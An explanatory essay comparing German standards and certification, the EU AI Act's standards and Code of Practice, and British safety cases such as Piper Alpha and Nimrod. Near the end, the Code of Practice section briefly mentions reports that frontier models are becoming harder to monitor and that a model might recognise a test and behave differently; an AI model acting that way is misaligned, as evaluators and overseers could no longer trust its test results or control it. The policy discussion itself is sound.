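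The calculation works for parts that fail at random. Software fails because of design mistakes, which the standard addresses by recommending design, programming and testing methods that become more demanding at higher levels. There is little evidence that software written with SIL 3 methods fails ten times less often than software written with SIL 2 methods, so for software the level is a better indication of how carefully engineers worked than of how often the program will fail. The standard also requires an independent assessment, and at SIL 4 the assessors must come from a separate organisation.

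### Where the chain is weak

The whole chain depends on existing practice. There was little experience with breeders the size of Kalkar's, so officials had to judge from expert opinions. The third legal level was designed for such cases, but it only requires officials to consult the best available science. This is little help when the scientists disagree or have not yet studied the hazard.

Committees add a further delay. According to DIN, the time needed to write a standard depends mainly on how quickly the experts reach consensus. In a 1998 dispute over sound insulation, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a DIN standard may lag behind the generally accepted rules of technology, so a builder who follows the standard exactly can still lose in court.

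Companies have the strongest reasons to send people to these committees. Germany's Federal Administrative Court warned in 1987 that DIN's committees include representatives of industries and firms, who argue for those firms' interests, and that judges should not uncritically accept the results as pure expertise. Large firms also find it easier to take part, and DIN acknowledges that small and medium-sized companies often struggle to contribute.

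DIN has a safeguard against capture, which KAN's *50th anniversary of the contract between DIN and the German government* (2025) describes as a block vote. If a committee cannot reach consensus, it may not decide against the unanimous vote of any one stakeholder group. KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in standards work, belongs to such a group and so has reason to like the rule. The rule gives a minority the power to stop a bad standard, but it is less useful for getting a good one written, and it works only for groups that can afford to send someone.

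### The PIP breast implants

The certificate is the part of the chain the public sees, and it can cover much less than people assume. The best-documented example is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker whose notified body was TÜV Rheinland.

The following facts come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also certified the design of PIP's silicone implants. The design file named a gel made by NuSil, but PIP had been filling many implants with a different gel since October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and health authorities recommended that the women affected have the implants removed as a precaution. French courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

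PIP's purchasing records showed that in 2004 the company bought no NuSil gel, although it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in audits from November 2004 onwards.

In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable, after finding no fault on its part in 2015. The judges thought that comparing gel purchases with implant production would have exposed a mismatch, and that this should have led to unannounced inspections, which would have uncovered the fraud (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each.

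TÜV Rheinland rejects this. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), it states that it certified PIP's quality management system, as European law required, and never tested the implants. It describes itself as a victim of the fraud and counts more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims against it, as well as dismissals in Belgium, Italy and Spain. In the French case it also argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because PIP bought many materials for many products and a gap in orders could mean that PIP was using up old stock.

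In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a device may not comply. The dispute therefore depended on whether TÜV had seen such a sign. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation decided that the mismatch between purchases and production was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. Old stock might explain a year of low purchases, but TÜV should at least have asked about a year without any.

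The same judgment overturned part of the Aix ruling because the appeal court had blamed TÜV for certification from April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the cases went back to an appeal court in Lyon. French courts have kept to the principle since then. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, cites two 2024 rulings on the certifier's liability.

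In September 2013 the European Commission had already recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits and compare the quantities of crucial raw materials with the number of finished products, a comparison TÜV had not made.

Another TÜV company, TÜV SÜD, is now in court over a much deadlier failure. Its Brazilian subsidiary declared a mining dam at Brumadinho stable a few months before it collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people. About 1,500 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from the company in Munich, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights group that campaigns on the case. TÜV SÜD denies liability. The trial resumed on 2 December 2026. One open question is what a TÜV SÜD engineer knew about the dam, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Tödliche Umweltkatastrophe* (2026).

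### A German-led standard that requires a safety case

The car industry does not fit the usual picture of German safety engineering. In the early 2000s German carmakers and suppliers began adapting IEC 61508 to cars, and their work became the basis of ISO 26262, first published in 2011. The standard covers hazards from faulty electrical and electronic systems, such as an airbag that fires on the motorway. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause harm, and how well the driver or others could prevent it. These ratings determine the hazard's level, from A to D, with D the strictest.

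ISO 26262 also requires the developer to produce a safety case for the system's functional safety. This form of argument is usually associated with Britain. Reviewers must then check the case. At the strictest level, they must be independent of the department that built the system, but they may work for the same company. The standard does not require a certificate from a body like TÜV.

A carmaker can fill much of its safety case with documents that other parts of ISO 26262 already require, so the case may resemble a compliance file more than a freely constructed British argument. German engineers still chose to include the safety case in the standard. Their industry had a highly developed system of standards and inspectors, but for software-controlled cars they also wanted a written explanation of why the completed tests and checklists show that the vehicle is safe.

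## How the German and European standards system is being applied to AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI under the New Approach, with general legal requirements, harmonised standards and a CE mark. Most of these rules concern "high-risk" AI, roughly systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the standards were not ready.

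### A hiring tool on its way to market

A hypothetical company in Cologne that builds software to read job applications and rank the applicants first has to classify the software. The Act's Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, and a system is normally high-risk if its maker intends it for one of them. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the Commission's draft guidelines say that the maker should classify the system before it goes on sale, and that several systems that jointly influence a decision count as one. An employer who uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants changes its purpose and generally takes over the maker's legal duties.

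A maker can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts files, and so should not count as high-risk. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Commission wanted to stop requiring makers to register such systems in an EU database. Lawmakers kept a shortened registration. The Cologne company cannot use the exemption from high-risk status because its software profiles people, and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

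The company must then manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs and give users instructions. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and people must be able to oversee it. The company also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

These requirements leave a lot open. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of equally qualified women. The Act requires the company to look for bias in its data, correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. But it gives no figure for how large a gap or how much remaining risk is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to help companies decide, and following them brings the presumption of conformity.

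The company carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool. No outside body has to check the tool before it goes on sale, even if the company has followed no harmonised standard. Once the tool is on sale, the company must monitor it and report serious incidents. A market surveillance authority can demand the documents, order corrections or take the tool off the market. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

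### An AI camera on a metal press

The route is different for AI built into a product. For example, a metal press may have an AI camera system that stops the press when a hand comes too close. The camera system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. Software that only predicts when the press needs oil is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody.

Until July 2026, the AI Act was due to apply to this camera alongside the EU's Machinery Regulation. Niestadt reports that business organisations warned in March that the duties would overlap and might conflict. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of the overlap. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements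 to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can follow those written for the AI Act and get the presumption of conformity.

The press maker therefore has one main law to follow instead of two, but the technical requirements may be much the same, since the Omnibus requires a consistent level of protection. The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to examine safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

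| System | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool, and most other uses listed in Annex III | The maker |
| Biometric system listed in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications cover the requirements and it has applied them in full; otherwise an outside body |
| AI safety component in a lift, medical device or similar product | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI requirements added to the assessment |
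| AI safety component in a machine | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires |

Some product laws let a maker avoid an outside inspection by following harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, the maker of a product with high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitutes, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for AI. Missing standards could therefore force such a maker to pay for an inspection, whereas the Cologne company may assess itself whether or not the standards exist. There seems to be little reason for a ranking tool that can shut people out of jobs to have the easier route, other than that inspectors already existed for products but not for recruitment software.

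Existing notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess products, may assess AI in the products they already cover if they have shown certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Applicants must specify which technologies they can assess. The official list ranges from rule-based expert systems to "agentic AI", software that carries out tasks on its own, which is listed under emerging technologies.

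### The standards are late

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies in which DIN and its electrical counterpart represent Germany, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

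In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures, which they defend in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The responsible working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. Each draft would still go to a public enquiry, but if the result was positive, the bodies could skip the formal vote that normally follows. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version.

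An expert could therefore point out a serious mistake during the enquiry and still see it in the published standard. Once the Commission had cited that standard, makers who followed it would have the presumption of conformity until a better version replaced it. The fast track also moves the detailed work from a large committee to a small group, although German courts already worry about who sits on much larger committees. CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that work on the next version will begin immediately after publication.

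Complaints about the committee predate the fast track. In July 2025 a complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the committee's members and minutes were not public and that big technology companies predominated in it. The European Commission replied that it reviews finished standards and cites only those it assesses positively. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request that the Commission do more about transparency.

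By the summer of 2026, most of the drafts could at least be read. The table combines the July overview in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with dates from Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited in the Official Journal 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until 30 July |
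| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry until 20 August |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Enquiry finished by July, comments under review |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; data quality and governance | Enquiry expected in September |

On 21 October the quality management standard was still the only one the Commission had cited. It had gone through a formal vote after all. A German expert, Christian Grafenauer, convened the working group, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European consumer body ANEC took part from the beginning.

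EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which concerns the maker's quality management system. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" here means compliance with the Act. The standard therefore covers much less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in saying that it "changes everything". The Cologne company can use it to show that it has proper procedures for testing its tool, but not that a shortlisting gap of 6 percentage points is acceptable. The PIP case depended on a similar distinction between a maker's procedures and its product. The drafts on risk management and bias are closer to what a rejected applicant would care about, but neither was finished.

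### Fixed dates

In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products, the period would have been twelve months and the latest date 2 August 2028. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted such a link. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, preferred fixed dates, and the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay.

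Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council turned the two latest dates into fixed ones, hoping for more clarity. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The rules will now apply to hiring tools and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless lawmakers postpone them a second time.

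Systems already on sale when the new requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the Cologne company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards, which gives it a reason to avoid significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Germany's supervisor and its test catalogue

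Every member state had to name authorities to enforce the Act by August 2025. Germany did so almost a year late, when its implementing law, the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026. The law gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways. The agency will supervise AI in personnel management, education and critical infrastructure, according to Schäfer's article *Bundesnetzagentur* on the German technology site ComputerBase. It is therefore the authority that can intervene if the Cologne company's tool discriminates.

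Other authorities supervise AI in the areas they already regulate, such as the financial regulator BaFin in finance and the state media authorities in the media. A new centre inside the Bundesnetzagentur will help them with difficult questions and try to ensure that they interpret the Act consistently. The agency will also handle complaints, advise companies and run a controlled environment in which small firms can test new systems.

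The TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies, welcomed the decision to concentrate market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur. In *KI-MIG*, it also asked the government to build up capable surveillance authorities quickly. Its members sell inspections and have an interest in strict rules, but the request is reasonable. For a hiring tool, the authority may be the first outsider with the power to inspect it, and may do so only after the tool has ranked thousands of applicants.

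German researchers have also tried to work out what an AI inspection would involve. In 2021 the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems published a catalogue for assessing AI applications, covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The developer first considers how much harm a failure in each area could cause. Where the harm could be significant, it sets targets, measurable if possible, documents the steps it took to meet them and its test results, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

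The catalogue requires the Cologne company to set its own numerical target and defend it. The company might choose a maximum shortlisting gap of 3 percentage points, explain the choice and then report that its tool misses the target. The result has much in common with a British safety case, even though Fraunhofer built the catalogue with certification in mind. Fraunhofer later joined TÜV AI.Lab, the electrical engineers' association VDE and other partners in MISSION KI, a government-funded project that developed a voluntary quality standard for AI below the high-risk threshold.

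### The Code of Practice and the model report

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. The strictest apply to the most capable models, which could cause "systemic" risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models and instead points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

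Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show compliance with the Act, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity. Developers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

The safety chapter requires two main documents. The first is a framework, a general policy on how the developer assesses and responds to risks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, shows what one could look like. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that its models have not reached, and lists the safeguards each tier requires.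 In METR's example, a model reaches one cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing it, and before release it must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities.

The second document is a model report, which the developer normally gives the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, what it can do, how it tends to behave and how the developer expects people to use it. It must explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer also explains how it decided to proceed. It supplies as evidence its risk analysis, test results with samples of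 the model's answers, a description of its safeguards and their limits, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

Suppose a new model solves half of the hacking challenges that take an expert five hours, but far fewer of the eight-hour ones. Under the METR example, the developer could argue that the model is below the tier. The developer would have to show that its testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability, and that the margin was large enough to allow for mistakes. It should also say what would make the argument fail, such as a new tool that made the model much better at hacking. If that happened, the developer would have to test again and update the report.

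This is close to a safety case. The report makes a claim about acceptable risk, supports it with evidence and states when the claim would stop being true, which many safety cases for ordinary machines do badly. But the Code does not require the developer to set out each step from the evidence to the claim, so a reader may have to reconstruct the argument from a long list of test results. The developer also chooses the tiers. A tier based on hacking ability gives little information about how often criminals would use that ability or how much damage they would do. METR states that it does not believe its example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

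Checking compliance is a larger problem, because the AI Office can investigate and fine developers, but they do not need its approval before releasing a model. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 a group of organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify details such as test results and the amount of computing power used. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and how the companies have changed their practices in response. It also wants to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which would weaken any argument that relies on monitoring.

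The Code also departs from German usage by calling for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as one that goes beyond best practice. That definition is closer to the "state of science and technology" in German nuclear law than to the *Stand der Technik*.

### Standards before practice

Germany's boiler standards followed years of inspections. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the committee has to write its standards before most makers have been through an assessment, and no inspector will build up experience by visiting one maker of hiring tools after another. Incident reports can provide some of the missing experience, but a biased ranking is much harder to notice than a burst boiler, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how the software ranked anyone else.

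In a white paper from Sapienza University of Rome, Galisai (2026) defends standardising AI while accepting that it is unusually difficult, because systems behave partly at random, depend on their data and change over their lifetimes, and because methods for evaluating them are immature. Galisai proposes two layers of standards. General standards would specify the process a maker follows and the evidence it keeps, and sector profiles would set thresholds and acceptance criteria.

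This works for much of the job, because a committee can decide what a log must contain, or how a maker should document a bias test, without knowing which result is good enough. IEC 61508 already treats software this way. The Omnibus also takes a step towards the second layer by requiring the Commission to request standards that combine the AI requirements with those for particular products.

Whoever writes a recruitment profile would still need to set a threshold, deciding, for example, whether shortlisting 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women is acceptable. That is a judgement about fairness, which more engineering experience would not settle. A standards committee is an odd place to make it, especially if outsiders cannot find out who the members are. If the profile leaves the number out, the company can follow every standard, gain the presumption of conformity and still have set its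 own threshold.

CEN and CENELEC have a more practical reply, which is to publish now and revise soon. Makers can try out a mediocre first edition and critics can point to its specific faults. Without it, there may be no standard at all in December 2027. But the plan depends on quick revisions, and the first cited standard took almost three and a half years from the Commission's original request.

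For general-purpose models, the Code may be a better way to build up the missing experience. The AI Office receives reports from several developers, much as the Mannheim inspectors saw several firms' boilers, and can compare which tests and arguments hold up after release. The Commission has started with a part of the Code where experience already exists. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines who in a company should oversee, own, monitor and provide assurance about risks, and draws partly on other safety-critical industries to turn the answers into a checklist. But those industries have no comparable experience of testing a machine that might recognise the test and behave differently as a result.

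## Britain: from a general duty to a written safety case

In Britain's most dangerous industries, a company has to persuade a regulator to accept its safety case. Britain developed this system over about 35 years, mostly in response to disasters.

### From factory rules to a general duty

Britain has had factory inspectors since 1833, and by the 1960s they were enforcing a large body of detailed rules. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, had been writing safety cases since the 1950s, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) in *Safety Cases*. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, links the idea to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a licence to run a nuclear site, and licence holders must create and maintain a safety case.

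Other workplaces kept their rulebooks until the 1970s. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review them. The committee reported in June 1972. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) summarises its main complaints: there was too much law, some of it had little to do with real dangers, and too many separate inspectorates enforced it. The volume of law also led people to think that safety was the government's job. The committee wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system", in which managers and workers would take responsibility for the risks around them.

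The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put this into law. It gave employers a general duty to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, and replaced the industry inspectorates with a single regulator, HSE. The Act does not require a safety case. But if HSE prosecutes an employer for breaking the general duty, section 40 makes the employer prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, which is much easier if the employer has already written down the reasons for its decisions.

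### Piper Alpha

Offshore oil and gas made the same change about twenty years later, after first moving in the opposite direction. When exploration of the North Sea began in 1964, the responsible minister told companies to follow the oil industry's own code of practice. The only penalty a company faced for ignoring it was losing its licence. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank, killing 13 people. The inquiry recommended a statutory rulebook, although it thought generalisations about such a complex industry could be "both inapt and dangerous".

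Parliament authorised the rulebook in 1971, a year before the Robens report, but officials did not finish its eleven sets of regulations until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, when big fields such as Forties, Brent and Piper had already been producing for at least four years. From 1977 the general duty in the 1974 Act also applied offshore, so operators had to follow two regimes with conflicting philosophies. The Department of Energy enforced both while also licensing oil production. A government committee reviewed the arrangement in 1980 and left it unchanged, over the objections of two members who suspected that the regulator and the industry might have "shared values".

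On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform used equipment that another shift had not finished maintaining. The permit-to-work system, through which they should have learned this, had broken down. Gas escaped and exploded, disabling the fire controls. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, fed the fire by continuing to pump oil and gas into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 men.

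Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. He found that the operator, Occidental, was unprepared for a major emergency, and that the Department of Energy's inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use". He also blamed the rulebook, which in his view encouraged companies to comply with rules instead of studying the risks on their own platforms, and dealt poorly with dangers that arise when several components interact. He made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. HSE took over offshore safety, each operator had to write a safety case, and regulations that set goals replaced many of the detailed rules. Some detailed rules stayed. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore platforms for HSE from 1991 to 2001 and worked on the new regime, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Cullen wanted both kinds.

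Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it may seem. People on the platform often ignored its permit system, and they could also ignore one described in a safety case. The reforms changed the regulator and the type of rule at the same time, so any later improvement might be due to better inspectors.

### One argument about a pump

Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, nobody may operate a platform until HSE has accepted its safety case. The operator must show that its management system will ensure that it complies with the law, that it has adequate arrangements for audits, and that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable.

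Suppose a company wants to run a new gas platform. It first sets the scope by describing the platform, its equipment, its crew and their work. Engineers, preferably with help from people who will work on board, then list hazards such as ship collisions, storms, helicopter crashes and gas leaks. Starting a pump that a maintenance crew has opened can cause a leak. The company has two barriers against this. Operators can see from a written permit that the pump is open, and a padlock on the switch stops them from starting it.

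| Part of the argument | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | In any one year, the chance that both barriers fail during the same repair is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Context | Crews open a pump 50 times a year |
| Argument | The permit and the padlock would have to fail independently |
| Evidence about permits | 3 failures in 3,000 repairs on the company's other platforms |
| Evidence about padlocks | 3 failures in the same 3,000 repairs |

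Each barrier fails in one of every 1,000 repairs. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in one of every million repairs. With 50 repairs a year, the yearly chance of both failing in the same repair is 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, which more than satisfies the claim.

Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle and each piece of evidence a "solution" in a circle. A "strategy" explains how the author divides a large claim into smaller ones, and context boxes define the terms. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, uses the three elements in its name. Both notations draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished the data behind a claim from the "warrant", the reason for thinking the data support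 it. The York researchers first tried using Toulmin's scheme directly. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account of the work for Britain's national assessment of university research, they developed GSN because industrial users needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail.

The warrant in the pump argument is that the two barriers fail independently. In CAE it belongs in the argument box, and in GSN the author can attach it to the strategy as an assumption, but neither notation requires the author to prove it.

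A good assessor would question that assumption first by asking who looks after the permits and who keeps the padlock keys. If the shift supervisor does both, one rushed handover can defeat both barriers. The assessor can then compare the two lists of failures. Suppose one repair appears on both. If the barriers were independent, the chance of such an overlap would be only about 0.3 percent. The company would then have seen both barriers fail together once in 3,000 repairs, or about once in 60 years at 50 repairs a year. One event is too few for a reliable estimate, but it is enough to reject a figure of once in 20,000 years. Hawkins calls this kind of challenge "undercutting", because the assessor accepts that the company's records are accurate but attacks the link between them and the claim.

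HSE could withhold acceptance until the company fixed the problem, perhaps by giving the keys to the maintenance crew or fitting a device that prevents an open pump from starting. The operator remains responsible for safety after HSE accepts the safety case. It must follow the procedures in that safety case and can face criminal charges if it doesn't.

The operator must also keep the case up to date and get HSE's acceptance again for any revision that makes it materially different. The 1992 regulations required operators to resubmit every case every three years. HSE found that this produced a lot of paperwork and less benefit each time, so new regulations in 2005 replaced resubmission with a thorough review every five years. Operators must also summarise how they consulted the workforce. HSE now wants full numerical analysis only where the risk is high and the problem complex, so a real case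 might cover the pump in a few sentences. The mistaken assumption could then go unnoticed in a phrase like "two layers of protection".

The computer scientist John Rushby suggests in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a committee writing a standard also builds a generic safety case, in effect, when it decides what evidence to require, but generally does not record it. A company whose boiler follows a German standard may therefore benefit from better reasoning than it would have produced alone, yet have no way to check whether that reasoning applies to an unusual boiler. The British method opens the reasoning to criticism, but this helps only if someone competent reads it.

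### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system for putting it out. The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

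*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

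According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the Ministry of Defence left the Nimrod safety case entirely to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40 percent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case also did not address the missing fire suppression.

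The review found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents, often to justify their invoices, and some of their GSN charts were yards long. The consultants gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors tended to check the process but not the substance, much as TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system without testing its implants. Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases while investigating the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. One witness said that auditors chased paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

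Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the equipment a major part in the work. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", as a reminder that the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. The new name probably changes little, but involving the maintainers is a better idea because they are most likely to know where an old aircraft leaks.

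### Does writing a safety case bias its author?

Most of these faults concern who wrote the documents and why. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, thinks the method itself is part of the problem. Her best-known critique is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins summarises her central objection as confirmation bias, meaning that an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore contrary evidence. She also objects that companies write safety cases after the design is finished, too late for the argument to improve it, and that the exercise can turn into paperwork.

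Leveson prefers to require a set process, such as a rigorous hazard analysis. In a mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, objected that developers choose their evidence under any regime, and that good records can hide a useless review. Leveson (2014) answered that a required process avoids the bias because the company does not select what to tell the regulator. Leveson is right that a required process leaves less room for selection than a safety case does. But an engineer who must perform a hazard analysis still decides how hard to look, and may be just as reluctant as one writing a safety case to find something that delays the project.

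Leveson also said in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures do not support her. Those figures are not strong evidence for safety cases either, because they begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, and so cannot show what it changed.

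Habli and colleagues, all from the University of York, where GSN originated, accept part of the criticism. They reject the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, since researchers have long advised them to start early and continue throughout a system's life. But they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Leveson may be closer to ordinary practice on timing than the York reply suggests, since Hawkins, who co-wrote it, later acknowledged that companies sometimes leave the safety case until the end.

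Hawkins's own remedy is to make authors look for flaws in their argument while they are building it. In the example of an insulin infusion pump, the initial argument covers the three hazards in the pump's hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Before adding more detail, the authors must ask how each part of the argument could fail. For instance, hospital staff might use the pump in ways the manual does not describe, or the log might be incomplete. Some patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, which shows that the log is incomplete.

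The authors add the missing hazard and a claim that the company has dealt with it. They also have to explain why anyone should trust the rest of the log, and give users a way to report new hazards. Independent reviewers then look for anything the authors missed. This method is sensible and would have suited the Nimrod, whose fuel leaks dated back to the 1970s. But Hawkins designed the example and knew which hazard was missing, so the example does not show that authors find more hazards with the method than without it.

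### What the evidence shows and what the regulator must do

Habli and colleagues make the same complaint about safety cases as a whole. Researchers have produced many notations, tools and mathematical methods, but very few studies of whether safety cases make anything safer. The main review of their effectiveness relied on earlier literature, little of it systematic, and on interviews with practitioners, so Habli and colleagues call the evidence weak. They add that other safety methods have rarely been properly tested either, so the useful question is where and how a safety case works better than the alternatives.

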